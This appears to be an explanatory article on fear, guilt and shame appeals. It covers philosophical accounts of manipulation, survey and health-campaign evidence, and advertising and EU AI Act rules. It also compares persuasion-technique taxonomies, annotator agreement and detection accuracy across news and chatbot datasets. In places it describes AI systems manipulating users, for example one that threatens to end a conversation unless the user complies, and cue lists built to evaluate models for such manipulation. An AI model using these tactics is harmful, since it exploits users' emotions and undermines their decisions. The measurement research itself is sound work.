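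Mike seems to have manipulated his daughter. But he believes her guilt is appropriate, so he isn't trying to give her an emotion he regards as faulty, and Noggle's definition doesn't apply to him.

One reply is to judge the emotion by an objective standard. By that standard, Janice's guilt is out of proportion to a holiday, whatever Mike thinks, so he has manipulated her. But people could then manipulate others by honest mistake. A firefighter who passed on a false statistic in good faith would be a manipulator, because the fear it caused would be excessive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent about whose standard matters.

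#### Pressure

Nagging and emotional blackmail raise a different difficulty, because they don't seem to give anyone a faulty belief or emotion. Suppose Tom's mother makes clear that she will sulk for a week if he doesn't visit. Tom correctly expects her to sulk, and it is reasonable for him to dread it.

In later work, Noggle argues that this kind of pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Tom thinks he should stay at home and rest, but he gives in to escape the unpleasantness. This proposal covers both pressure and trickery with one definition, and Noggle has debated it with the philosopher Shlomo Cohen in the Journal of Practical Ethics. But it may not cover every case. If Tom calmly works out that a visit would be less trouble than a week of sulking, he has made no mistake, but his mother has still pressured him.

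#### Whose interests?

Barnhill's definition is close to Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. On this definition, manipulation makes people fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically bad for them, or probably bad for them in the circumstances. The condition excludes some harmless cases. If a friend makes a nervous speaker slightly more confident than her talk deserves, the speaker's confidence is faulty but probably helps her.

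Manipulation can also benefit the person manipulated. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so her friend Irving makes her feel far guiltier about wavering than she should. Staying away is good for Tonya, and Irving may have been right to do it, but people would still naturally say that he manipulated her.

Barnhill can reply that exaggerated guilt is typically bad for people, even if it helps Tonya. Irving then still meets the definition, but this means an appeal can be manipulative without harming the person who receives it.

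### Hidden influence and the open guilt trip

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as using technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. More generally, they hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", which the person is unaware of and couldn't easily discover.

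A man who knows that his wife still feels guilty about forgetting a birthday might casually mention birthdays during an argument about money. She becomes less willing to argue and doesn't realise why. He exploits her guilt without lying.

This view fits how people feel when they find out someone has manipulated them. It also separates manipulation from coercion, because a person robbed at gunpoint knows why she is handing over her purse.

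The father's guilt trip is the obvious counterexample, because Janice knows what he wants and can see how he is trying to get it. Klenk gives another example, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which an employee competes for promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and is open about wanting her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion.

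Defenders of the hidden-influence view deny that such cases are manipulation. They argue that once Janice knows her father is trying to make her feel guilty, she can take this into account like any other fact. In their view, he has coerced her if she can't resist, but if she can resist and gives in anyway, she has made her own decision for a bad reason.

This reply leaves out influence that people can resist only by putting up with something unpleasant. Janice could still go to New York, but she would spend the holiday feeling guilty. Mike has made the trip less pleasant without telling her anything new about how dangerous the city is. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a similar case in 1986. A patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug, but takes it because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, so she hasn't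 coerced him, but she hasn't persuaded him that he needs the drug either.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence. Suppose a car salesman says, "Imagine what your colleagues would think if they saw you in this." On this view, the salesman has manipulated the buyer if the buyer falls for the appeal to his pride without noticing it, but not if he sees through it, even though the salesman did the same thing in both cases.

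One consequence is that a government could in principle end manipulation by teaching everyone to recognise it, even if salesmen kept using the same tactics. The training videos described in the previous section may protect viewers, but they don't make the people who write manipulative posts more honest.

Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this problem. But Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues reject that definition, and it wouldn't cover Mike, who never tried to hide anything.

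### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition concerns how the manipulator chooses a method. On his view, an attempt to influence someone is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. The manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something.
2. The manipulator doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it.

One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk originally called this "careless influence", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he dropped "careless" because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan cleverly.

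Klenk's account implies that an honest campaign can still be manipulative. Suppose the fire service tests ten leaflets and prints whichever one gets the most people to press the button, without caring whether it explains anything. Even if the winning leaflet is true and gives parents an excellent reason to act, the fire service has manipulated them, because it would have printed an irrelevant picture if that had worked better.

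Critics can object that this makes too much influence manipulative, including a lot of advertising and much of what parents do to get small children dressed. Klenk accepts the implication but denies that manipulation is always wrong. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he nevertheless rejects Noggle's account, which he regards as the most influential. A drawback of a neutral definition is that calling something manipulative no longer implies that anything is wrong with it.

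Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator, but the case doesn't give enough detail to be sure. Mike meets both conditions if he would have said anything to keep Janice at home. If he kept repeating himself because he wanted her to see that her parents' distress matters, he was trying to show her a reason, though an observer might hear the same words in either case.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Cohen, for instance, thinks manipulation involves many features, none of which every case must have. As a practical alternative, Barnhill has more recently suggested identifying the feature that makes people complain of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem. For emotional appeals, the features worth checking include whether the claim is true and whether the emotion is relevant to what the sender wants.

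### When an emotion is relevant

Logic textbooks have traditionally listed appeals to force or fear (*argumentum ad baculum*) and appeals to pity (*argumentum ad misericordiam*) as fallacies. However, the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued in books such as *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992) that these appeals are often reasonable. He thought they become fallacies mainly when the emotion isn't relevant to the question under discussion or when it covers up a lack of evidence.

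Suppose a student's father has died and she asks for more time to finish an essay. Her teacher's pity is relevant, because the teacher is deciding how to treat a student in her position. If she asks for a higher mark for the same reason, pity is irrelevant even though her loss is just as real, because a mark is supposed to reflect how good the essay is.

Whether an emotional appeal is relevant depends on the decision someone has to make. Pity for a defendant's children has no bearing on whether he is guilty, as Aristotle's warning suggests, but it may properly affect his sentence.

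A relevant emotion can still distract people from other things they need to know. A photograph of a starving child gives people a good reason to want to help, but it isn't evidence that a particular charity will get food to the child, and a donor who feels strongly enough may forget to check whether it will.

#### Reasons to act and reasons to believe

The sentence "Do this or you will be harmed" can give someone a good reason to act without giving them a reason to believe anything. Suppose a manager tells an engineer, "Approve this smoke alarm or you'll lose your job." The engineer needs her salary, so she has a reason to approve the alarm, but she has no reason to believe it works, because her salary doesn't affect whether it detects smoke.

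If she signs under protest, she may be acting wrongly, but she hasn't made an error in reasoning. She would make one if she concluded from the threat that the alarm is safe.

Most fear appeals recommend an action, so the prospect of harm is relevant to whether someone should take it. If a fire service says "Test your alarm or you may not wake up in a fire", that is a sound reason to test the alarm, provided it's true. It is also a warning rather than a threat, because the fire service won't cause the harm.

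It's easy to mistake a reason to act for a reason to believe. A parent has a strong reason to spend ten seconds testing a smoke alarm, even if a fire is very unlikely, because a fire could kill her children. But the horror of a fire doesn't make one more likely. If the leaflet convinces her that her house will probably burn down, she has confused the severity of a fire with her susceptibility to one, and a company that sells alarms might willingly leave that mistake uncorrected.

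Pascal's wager is a harder case. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they have so much to gain if God exists and so little to lose if not. He didn't present this as evidence that God exists. He advised those who couldn't believe to behave like believers until belief came. Whether that is a reasonable way to acquire a belief remains controversial.

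### Three matched pairs

The two messages in each pair below arouse the same emotion, but only one gives the recipient a good reason to do what it asks.

| | Sound appeal | Manipulative appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear** | A firefighter tells Tom, "This alarm is dead. If there's a fire tonight, you may not wake up. We can fit a new one free, or you can buy one at a hardware shop." | A salesman tells Tom, "This alarm is dead. If there's a fire tonight, you may not wake up. Sign up for our monitored system now, because the offer ends when I leave." |
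| **Guilt** | Tom's mother says, "You promised to drive me to the hospital and you never came. Will you take me on Thursday instead?" | Tom's mother says, "You promised to drive me to the hospital and you never came. The least you can do is lend your brother £2,000." |
| **Shame** | A senior doctor tells a colleague, "You've changed three patients' records to hide your mistakes. You've become dishonest. Tell the patients, and report yourself." | A senior doctor tells a colleague, "You misread a chart. You're a disgrace to medicine. If you had any self-respect, you'd take my night shifts." |

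The firefighter and the salesman describe the danger truthfully and in identical words, and the fear is in proportion to it. A dead alarm is a reason to get a working one, but the salesman offers no reason to choose an expensive system over a cheap replacement. His deadline also prevents Tom from finding out what else is available. If he mentioned the alternatives and gave Tom a week to decide, the same frightening sentences would be part of an ordinary sales pitch.

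Tom's mother has a genuine complaint in both versions. Taking her on Thursday would help make up for the missed lift, but lending his brother money would not. Tom may still lend the money to stop feeling guilty. His mother could also spoil the reasonable request by punishing him for refusing it. If he has to work on Thursday and she won't speak to him for a month, his guilt may be fitting, but he isn't really free to say no.

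The shame messages differ in how well the evidence supports them. Falsifying three records is good evidence that a doctor has become dishonest. Almost any doctor might misread a chart, so calling her a disgrace for it is both false and out of proportion. The night shifts have nothing to do with the error.

A shame appeal is harder to justify than a guilt appeal. The senior doctor can justify guilt by showing that his colleague did something wrong, but to justify shame he has to show what sort of person she is, and a single act rarely proves that. Even in the sound version, he could have made the same request without saying "You've become dishonest." That sentence is worth including only if her character matters to the decision, for instance because patients need to know whether they can trust her.

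An appeal can fail one of these tests without being manipulative. If the firefighter pressed the wrong button and concluded that the alarm was dead, his warning would be false, but most people would call it an error. The tests show whether Tom has good reason to do what he is asked. Whether someone manipulated him may also depend on what that person knew and intended.

### What the public considers manipulative

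Philosophers usually test definitions against their own sense of what counts as manipulation. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked members of the public instead. They compiled 42 influence techniques from earlier research, dropped two that confused people in a pilot study, and had 164 UK participants rate the other 40.

Participants imagined a conversation with someone who wanted them to do something for the speaker's benefit, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from their employer. They rated each technique on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated how harmful it was, how well it hid the speaker's intentions and how likely it was to work on them, again from 1 to 7:

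| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harmful | Hidden | Likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 | 4.17 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 | 4.23 |
| Making an emotional plea | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.46 | 3.43 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 | 3.16 |
| Blaming the victim | 4.98 | 4.99 | 3.02 | 1.85 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 | 2.70 |

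On average, people placed guilt slightly beyond manipulation, towards coercion. They also thought its purpose was fairly easy to see, if anything a little easier than that of logical reasons. This counts against the hidden-influence view as a description of how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation". Friendliness hid the speaker's intentions best, yet people considered it mostly harmless persuasion.

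Muir and colleagues then used the ratings to group the techniques. Eighteen fell mainly into a persuasion group, and twelve, including guilt, into a group that combined manipulation and coercion. The other ten, including emotional pleas, didn't clearly belong to either group. The participants therefore don't seem to have regarded emotion as manipulative in itself.

The imagined conversation probably made guilt appeals look worse. The requests all served the speaker, and nothing suggested that the participant had done anything wrong, so any guilt would have been undeserved. People might judge Tom's mother much less harshly for asking for the lift he had promised her.

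The scale is also hard to interpret because it places manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion. One person might choose 4 because guilt-tripping seemed clearly manipulative, and another because it seemed partly persuasive and partly coercive. Answers also varied with personality. The 10% of participants who most disliked being influenced rated the techniques as more harmful, more effective and better hidden than the 10% who minded it least.

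The study provides little evidence about fear or shame because the list had no separate item for either appeal. Threats can frighten people, but a threat is about harm the speaker will cause, whereas a fear appeal is usually a warning about a danger from somewhere else.

### Frightening or shaming people for their health

Health campaigns usually warn of real dangers, and the people who run them generally want to help. This makes their emotional appeals harder to judge than a dishonest salesman's.

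Defenders of frightening campaigns argue that diseases such as lung cancer really are frightening, and that a calm leaflet would understate the danger. Smokers may know the statistics without understanding what the disease would be like. A picture can help them understand, and their fear then matches the danger more closely, even if they learn no new facts.

Critics reply that campaigns also frighten people who can't easily act on the warning. An addicted smoker who has repeatedly failed to quit may get the anxiety without the benefit. Other people may already have the disease the campaign warns about. In 2010, New York City's health department ran a television advertisement warning that people with HIV were at higher risk of dementia, bone loss and anal cancer, even if they took medication. Some gay and AIDS organisations objected that it stigmatised people with the virus, while the activist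 Larry Kramer defended it as honest.

Shaming people is harder to defend. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan argued in 2013 for putting more social pressure on people who are overweight, which he called "stigmatization lite". He wrote that being shamed had done as much as the health risks to make him quit smoking. His critics answered that overweight people already face a great deal of stigma, which can make them eat more and avoid doctors.

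The shame appeals Callahan proposes are also misleading. They imply that being overweight reflects badly on a person's character, although genes, medication and income all affect body weight. A warning that obesity raises the risk of diabetes makes no such claim. And because social pressure comes from other people, its targets can't avoid it by ignoring a poster.

Someone could accept these objections and still argue that shaming people is justified if it saves lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers believe that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb may well be doing the right thing. On one common view, though, he still has a reason to use an honest method if it would work just as well.

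By this standard, a health service should compare a manipulative campaign with the best honest one rather than with doing nothing. Fear appeals have a small positive effect on average, so a truthful one that offers a remedy may meet the standard. Nobody has a good estimate of shame's average persuasive effect, so it is hard to argue that the benefits outweigh the distress.

### Advertising codes and the EU AI Act

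Advertising codes restrict unjustified appeals to fear whatever their effect, while the EU AI Act restricts manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The UK's code for non-broadcast advertising forbids marketers to cause fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and even justified fear must not be excessive. The International Chamber of Commerce's code, which many countries use as a model, similarly prohibits playing on fear without good reason. These rules resemble the tests of truth and proportion, and a regulator can apply them without showing that an advertisement changed anyone's decision. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise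 have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. Suppose a company's AI system wrote an advertisement that exaggerated the risk of fire, and Tom paid an unnecessary £10 a month for an alarm as a result. The advertisement could break the UK code because the fear was excessive, but a loss of £10 a month probably wouldn't count as significant harm under Article 5. The Act also covers manipulation through guilt, shame or any other emotion, whereas these advertising rules concern only fear and distress.

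## How lists of persuasion techniques define fear, guilt and shame

Researchers who count emotional appeals in newspapers or a chatbot's replies need definitions that different people can apply in the same way. They usually start with a list of defined persuasion techniques and ask people or software to mark every passage that fits one. The lists differ so much that the same sentence can count as a fear appeal in one study and go unmarked in another.

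### Lists for news

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis began work in the United States in 1937 to teach the public to recognise propaganda. Its well-known list had seven devices: name-calling, glittering generalities, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and bandwagon. The list had no separate entries for fear, guilt or shame, though a speaker could use name-calling to make people afraid of an opponent.

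Later lists were much longer. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) mention one author who lists at least 24 techniques and a Wikipedia page that discusses 69. They chose 18 for labelling news, keeping only techniques that appear in journalism and that a reader can recognise without looking anything up. This rule excluded card stacking, or presenting only one side of the evidence, because a labeller would have to know what the article had left out.

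This list has a single entry for "appeal to fear/prejudice", which means building support for an idea by making the population anxious or panicky about an alternative, possibly by drawing on preconceived judgements. The example is "stop those refugees; they are terrorists."

That example combines fear and prejudice, but a passage can appeal to one without the other. A warning about smoke involves no prejudice, and a sneer at foreigners may not frighten anyone, so counting the passages with this label doesn't show how many appealed to fear. The definition also doesn't mention a remedy, although fear appeals are more persuasive when they present one that works.

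The list was then used in SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build software for the same language task, and the organisers kept revising it. In 2020 they merged several rare techniques and dropped deliberate vagueness, according to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024). *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), which covered memes, had 22 techniques, and the 2023 competition had 23 in six groups. Appeals to fear and to prejudice remained a single technique in all these versions.

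Some newer lists separate fear from prejudice. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gives each its own entry among 48 strategies. In *ExTax*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the six SemEval groups with five emotions (fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness), but still leave out guilt and shame.

### Lists for conversation

Lists of persuasion techniques made for dialogue include guilt and shame. El-Sayed and colleagues compiled one for AI systems that generate text, and included "stimulation of negative emotions" among the manipulative strategies. Some of the same researchers later turned part of that list into eight manipulative cues for testing Google's models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines each cue.

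Other lists began with conversations between people. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels 4,000 film dialogues with 11 techniques, drawing on George Simon's book about manipulative people. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) introduces LegalCon, a dataset made from courtroom transcripts, some of them from television shows. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduces PUPPET, which was designed for chatbots that give everyday advice. PUPPET is the only list here with separate entries for fear, guilt and shame.

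| List | Fear | Guilt | Shame | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937 | No entry | No entry | No entry | None |
| Da San Martino and colleagues, news | Shared with prejudice: making the population anxious about an alternative | No entry | No entry | None |
| SemEval, 2021 and 2023 | Shared with prejudice; the 2021 definition is almost identical to the one above | No entry | No entry | Justification (2023) |
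| El-Sayed and colleagues, AI | Fearmongering: exaggerating or inventing dangers | Mentioned under "stimulation of negative emotions" but not defined | No entry | Manipulative strategies |
| Wang and colleagues, film dialogue | No entry; the closest is intimidation, meaning veiled threats | No entry; the closest is accusation, or suggesting that the victim is at fault, selfish or uncaring | Shaming or belittlement: making others feel inferior, unworthy or embarrassed | None |
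| Sheshanarayana and colleagues, courtrooms | Part of "emotional appeal": exploiting emotions instead of using logic or evidence | Guilt tripping: making someone feel guilty to control their behaviour | No entry | None |
| Shen and colleagues, AI advice | Fear/threat: stressing danger or loss to cause fear that biases decisions | Suggesting that refusing would be irresponsible or selfish | Shame spirals: turning small faults into general inadequacy | Pathos (emotional) levers |
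| Akbulut and colleagues, AI | Causing excessive negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers | Making someone feel that they have acted wrongly, or would by doing nothing | No entry | Manipulative cues |

Two lists that both include guilt may define it differently. PUPPET's example of guilt is asking the user to think about how disappointed their family would be by a choice they haven't made yet. Calling someone selfish for refusing criticises the person as well as the act, so some of what PUPPET counts as guilt is closer to shame.

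### Why the news lists leave out guilt and shame

Making people feel guilty usually means accusing them of something, which is hard to do in news written for a large audience. A mother knows that her son hasn't visited, but a reporter doesn't know what each reader has done. Frightening a large audience is easier, because a war or an epidemic can threaten everyone at once.

When journalists shame people, they usually shame someone other than the reader. A columnist who calls a minister a disgrace damages the minister's reputation, and the news lists cover this with labels such as name-calling. SemEval's "guilt by association", one of the labels in *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024), similarly means discrediting someone by linking them to a group that the audience dislikes. It does not refer to making readers feel guilty.

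Still, a writer can accuse a whole public of doing nothing, as the charity poster about Amina does. One of the articles that Da San Martino and colleagues labelled quotes Pope Francis: "Everyone is guilty for the good he could have done and did not do". The passage goes on to say that people who don't oppose evil feed it. This looks very much like a guilt appeal, but their list had no label for those, and they gave the passage as an example of the black-and-white fallacy, presenting two options as the only ones. Anyone using this list to count guilt appeals in the news would find none, however many there were.

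### The verdicts built into the definitions

Some lists only describe what a message does, while others include a judgment of it. SemEval-2023 groups appeals to fear with appeals to authority and popularity under "justification", as reasons a writer might give for a claim. El-Sayed and colleagues put fearmongering under manipulative strategies, which they consider highly likely to harm people's ability to decide for themselves.

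The order in which labellers answer questions can also make a label imply a judgement. For the film dialogues, labellers chose a technique only after deciding that a conversation was manipulative, so fair criticism that left someone ashamed should never be labelled "shaming". The same list includes "persuasion or seduction", which covers logical reasoning when someone uses it to lower another person's defences.

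Akbulut and colleagues define appeals to fear more strictly than appeals to guilt. An appeal to fear has to cause "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. An appeal to guilt only has to make someone feel that they have done wrong, whether or not they have.

Suppose the fire service writes: "Smoke can kill a sleeping child. You haven't tested your alarm since you moved in, and your children sleep under it." The news list and the Google DeepMind cues give opposite results:

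| Sentence | Da San Martino and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Smoke can kill a sleeping child." | Appeal to fear/prejudice | No cue, because the danger is real |
| "You haven't tested your alarm since you moved in, and your children sleep under it." | No label | Appeal to guilt |

Each list yields a count of one technique, so a researcher who compared only the totals would think the lists agreed. If the first sentence were "Smoke will probably kill your children this winter", it would count as a technique under both lists.

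Requiring exaggeration excludes truthful warnings, which brings the fear label closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. But it also makes the label harder to apply, because the labeller has to know whether a claim is true, such as a chatbot's statement that police facial recognition has led to the arrest of innocent people. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a broader definition, which covers any attempt to elicit anxiety, threat perception or hostility, including through honest warnings.

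The guilt cue has the opposite weakness, because even the fair complaint Tom's mother made about the missed hospital lift would count as manipulative. A high rate of guilt cues is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation than an equally high rate of fear cues.

PUPPET's definition of fear is harder to classify because it covers only fear that "biases decisions". Read strictly, this excludes a warning that helps someone decide well. But labellers see only the text, and the definition's example, "If you don't act now, you could lose everything you've worked for", doesn't show whether the danger is real.

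Shen and colleagues separate whether a message is manipulative from whether it is wrong. They judge whether it is manipulative by how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness and whether the sender has tailored it to the person. They judge whether it is wrong by who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether the result can be reversed. By these tests, Irving's guilt trip on Tonya could be manipulative without being wrong.

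### Where the labels overlap

**Loaded language** means words with strong emotional associations, such as "childish shouting". It concerns how a writer phrases something, while a fear appeal concerns the danger described. For example, "One house in this street had a fatal fire last year" is frightening but contains no loaded words. In the news articles, passages marked as loaded language averaged 24 characters, about the length of a phrase, and those marked as fear or prejudice averaged 94, about the length of a sentence. A frightening sentence that contains loaded words can receive both labels.

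El-Sayed and colleagues list **threats**, in which the speaker would cause the harm, separately from fearmongering. Their example is an AI system that ends a conversation unless the user complies. PUPPET combines the two as "Fear / Threat", although its definition mentions only danger, loss and bad outcomes.

**False urgency** often works through fear, because people worry about missing an opportunity. PUPPET's entry for scarcity mentions the "fear of missing out", but groups scarcity with tactics that affect attention. SemEval-2023 has an "appeal to time", and the Google DeepMind cues include "false urgency or scarcity". The salesman's claim to Tom that his offer would end when he left would therefore count as urgency, even though he frightened Tom first.

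Pity is the emotion hardest to separate from guilt. A labeller using PUPPET could label the remark by Tom's mother about her lonely Sundays as either guilt or pity. A labeller using the film list would have to choose between accusation and "playing the victim role". The courtroom list has guilt tripping, playing the victim and an entry for emotional appeals that mentions guilt, so three careful labellers could each choose a different label.

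### How well people agree

Researchers check a list by asking several people to label the same text and measuring how far they agree. On the usual measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly what chance would produce. Published results are mostly moderate or poor:

| List | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Which passages used which technique, before discussion | 0.24 and 0.28 for two pairs of labellers (γ) |
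| Wang and colleagues | Whether a dialogue was manipulative | 0.60 (κ) |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | Which techniques the main manipulator used | 0.41 (α) |
| Shen and colleagues | Which tactic a turn in the conversation used | 0.47 (α) |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Whether difficult replies contained a cue, experts compared with laypeople | −0.05 (α) |

The Greek letters stand for different formulas, so small differences between rows mean little. The measure for news is especially strict because labellers had to find each passage as well as name the technique. Each figure also combines several techniques, so the figure for fear alone might be higher or lower.

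*SemEval-2021 Task 6* reports a much higher average of 0.77, but this compares each labeller with the final set of labels instead of with the other labellers.

The news labellers disagreed mainly because one of them had overlooked a passage, and less often because they had labelled the same passage differently. When only one person in a pair had marked a passage, the final version kept it 53% of the time. One person working alone would therefore miss many real examples and mark many that a second person would reject.

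Labellers' opinions and tiredness can also affect their labels. Da San Martino and colleagues hired professionals because, in early trials, ordinary people seldom recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs. Some students who labelled film dialogues said that long sessions made them see manipulation in too many conversations.

### How well software finds these appeals

Labelling by hand is slow (the 451 news articles took 395 hours), so most large counts now rely on software. A common measure of the software's accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the software's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of all correct labels that the software finds.

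*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) uses a program trained on the 23 SemEval techniques. Across nine languages, the program's F1 score was 0.42 with equal weight for each labelled example and 0.24 with equal weight for each technique, which suggests that it performs worse on the rarer techniques. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also reached about 0.24 for courtroom techniques, though they used small language models that could run on a single graphics card.

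None of these scores is for fear alone. The closest are for the film dialogues, where Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date:

| Label | Correct labels found (recall) | Model's labels that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidation | 86% | 48% |
| Shaming or belittlement | 71% | 47% |
| Accusation | 53% | 45% |

More than half of the model's labels in each category were wrong. It also labelled about a third of the harmless dialogues as manipulative, and the researchers noticed that it tended to label swearing and general rudeness as manipulation. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the film results don't show how many fewer.

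Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as the judge for the eight Google DeepMind cues. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% on a harder set. The harder set contained only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with no obviously innocent ones, so accuracy on ordinary conversations is probably between the two.

A more capable model may not help much with the difficult replies, because people don't agree about them either. Experts agreed slightly more with the automated judge (0.15) than with laypeople (−0.05), but both figures are close to chance. Until people agree on whether a reply contains an appeal to fear, researchers have no reliable answer to compare with the software's.

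Different models also make different errors, so the number of techniques found in a conversation can depend on which model labels it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of everyday conversations with AI, GPT-5 mini found persuasion techniques more often than human experts did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found them less often. The researchers limited each model to three techniques per turn and counted a label as correct if either of two annotators had given it. Even then, only 58% of the labels from the best set-up, which used Gemini, were correct.

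## How common these appeals are in persuasive text, and why

Appeals to fear usually make up about 3% to 6% of the persuasion techniques that labellers find in collections of news, social media posts and political speeches. They are far less common than loaded language and usually less common than name-calling. This gives limited support to fear's reputation as one of the most common tools of persuasion. Guilt has the same reputation, but these collections can't be used to check how common appeals to guilt or shame are, because their lists of techniques have no label for either.

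### How fear ranks in labelled collections

Da San Martino and colleagues labelled 7,485 passages in 451 news articles in 2019. Loaded language accounted for 2,547 of the passages and name-calling for 1,294. Appeals to fear or prejudice ranked sixth of 18 techniques, with 367 passages, behind those two and repetition, exaggeration and doubt. Labellers marked both the original wording and each repeat of it, which inflated the count for repetition, so appeals to fear or prejudice should arguably rank fifth.

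Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, extended the collection to 536 articles and again found loaded language about twice as common as name-calling. In one part of this data, *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) counts 44 appeals to fear among 1,043 passages (4.2%), compared with 66 expressions of doubt (6.3%). Most of the articles came from the 2019 collection, so these figures are not independent confirmation.

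Other collections cover more languages and more kinds of text. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* gives shares for the multilingual news articles in SemEval-2023. *LIIR at SemEval-2021 task 6* (2021) and *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) give counts for two sets of memes. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* uses tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) labelled parliamentary debates from Bulgaria and Poland, as well as Russian Telegram posts, in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*.

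The percentages below are shares of all the techniques that labellers marked:

| Text | Loaded language | Name-calling | Fear or prejudice | Rank of fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2019 | 34% | 17% | 4.9% | 6th of 18 |
| News, SemEval-2023 | 22% | 16% | 5% | 6th of 23 |
| Memes, 2021 | 16% | 14% | 4.9% | Joint 6th of 22 |
| Memes, larger set | 11% | 10% | 2.6% | 11th of 22 |
| Tweets about Ukraine | 18% | 27% | 12% | 4th of 12 |
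| Bulgarian parliament | 12% | 11% | 2.8% | 12th of 25 |
| Polish parliament | 16% | 3% | 6.3% | 6th of 25 |
| Russian Telegram posts | 20% | 7% | 3.9% | 10th of 25 |

Appeals to fear were more common than name-calling only in the Polish debates, where 184 passages appealed to fear and 90 used name-calling. Parliamentary manners don't explain the Polish result, because Bulgarian members of parliament used name-calling about four times as often as appeals to fear.

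The tweets have by far the highest share of appeals to fear among labelled techniques, but labellers could give each tweet only one technique. In a news article, a frightening sentence with three loaded phrases could add three to the count for loaded language and one to the count for fear. A tweet with the same words would add one to a single category. Most tweets contained no technique, so only 492 of the 29,596 tweets (1.7%) were labelled as appeals to fear.

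Persuasion techniques are less evenly distributed in posts that mix two languages. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), loaded language, exaggeration, smears and name-calling made up 77.6% of 2,577 marked passages. None of the other 16 techniques, including appeals to fear, reached 5%.

These figures also depend on which texts researchers choose to label. In the 2019 collection, 82.5% of the articles came from outlets that a media-rating site had classed as propagandistic, and 133 of the 451 came from one website, Freedom Outpost. The results therefore describe partisan news better than news in general. In memes, a frightening picture can accompany harmless words, so labelling the text alone can miss the appeal. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* notes that appeals to fear turned up more often when labellers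 considered the image along with the text.

### How the unit of counting changes the ranking

Most of these collections count passages, so a two-word insult and a long warning each add one to the total. Researchers would need to account for length to measure how much of the text each technique takes up.

The 2019 news data make this possible, because Da San Martino and colleagues report the average length of a passage for each technique. For fear, 367 passages averaging 93.56 characters come to about 34,300 characters. The same calculation for the other leading techniques changes the order:

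| Technique | Passages | Average length (characters) | Total characters | Rank by passages | Rank by characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 562 | 123.21 | 69,200 | 5th | 1st |
| Loaded language | 2,547 | 23.70 | 60,400 | 1st | 2nd |
| Fear or prejudice | 367 | 93.56 | 34,300 | 6th | 3rd |
| Name-calling | 1,294 | 26.10 | 33,800 | 2nd | 4th |
| Causal oversimplification | 233 | 121.03 | 28,200 | 8th | 5th |
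| Exaggeration or minimisation | 571 | 45.36 | 25,900 | 4th | 6th |
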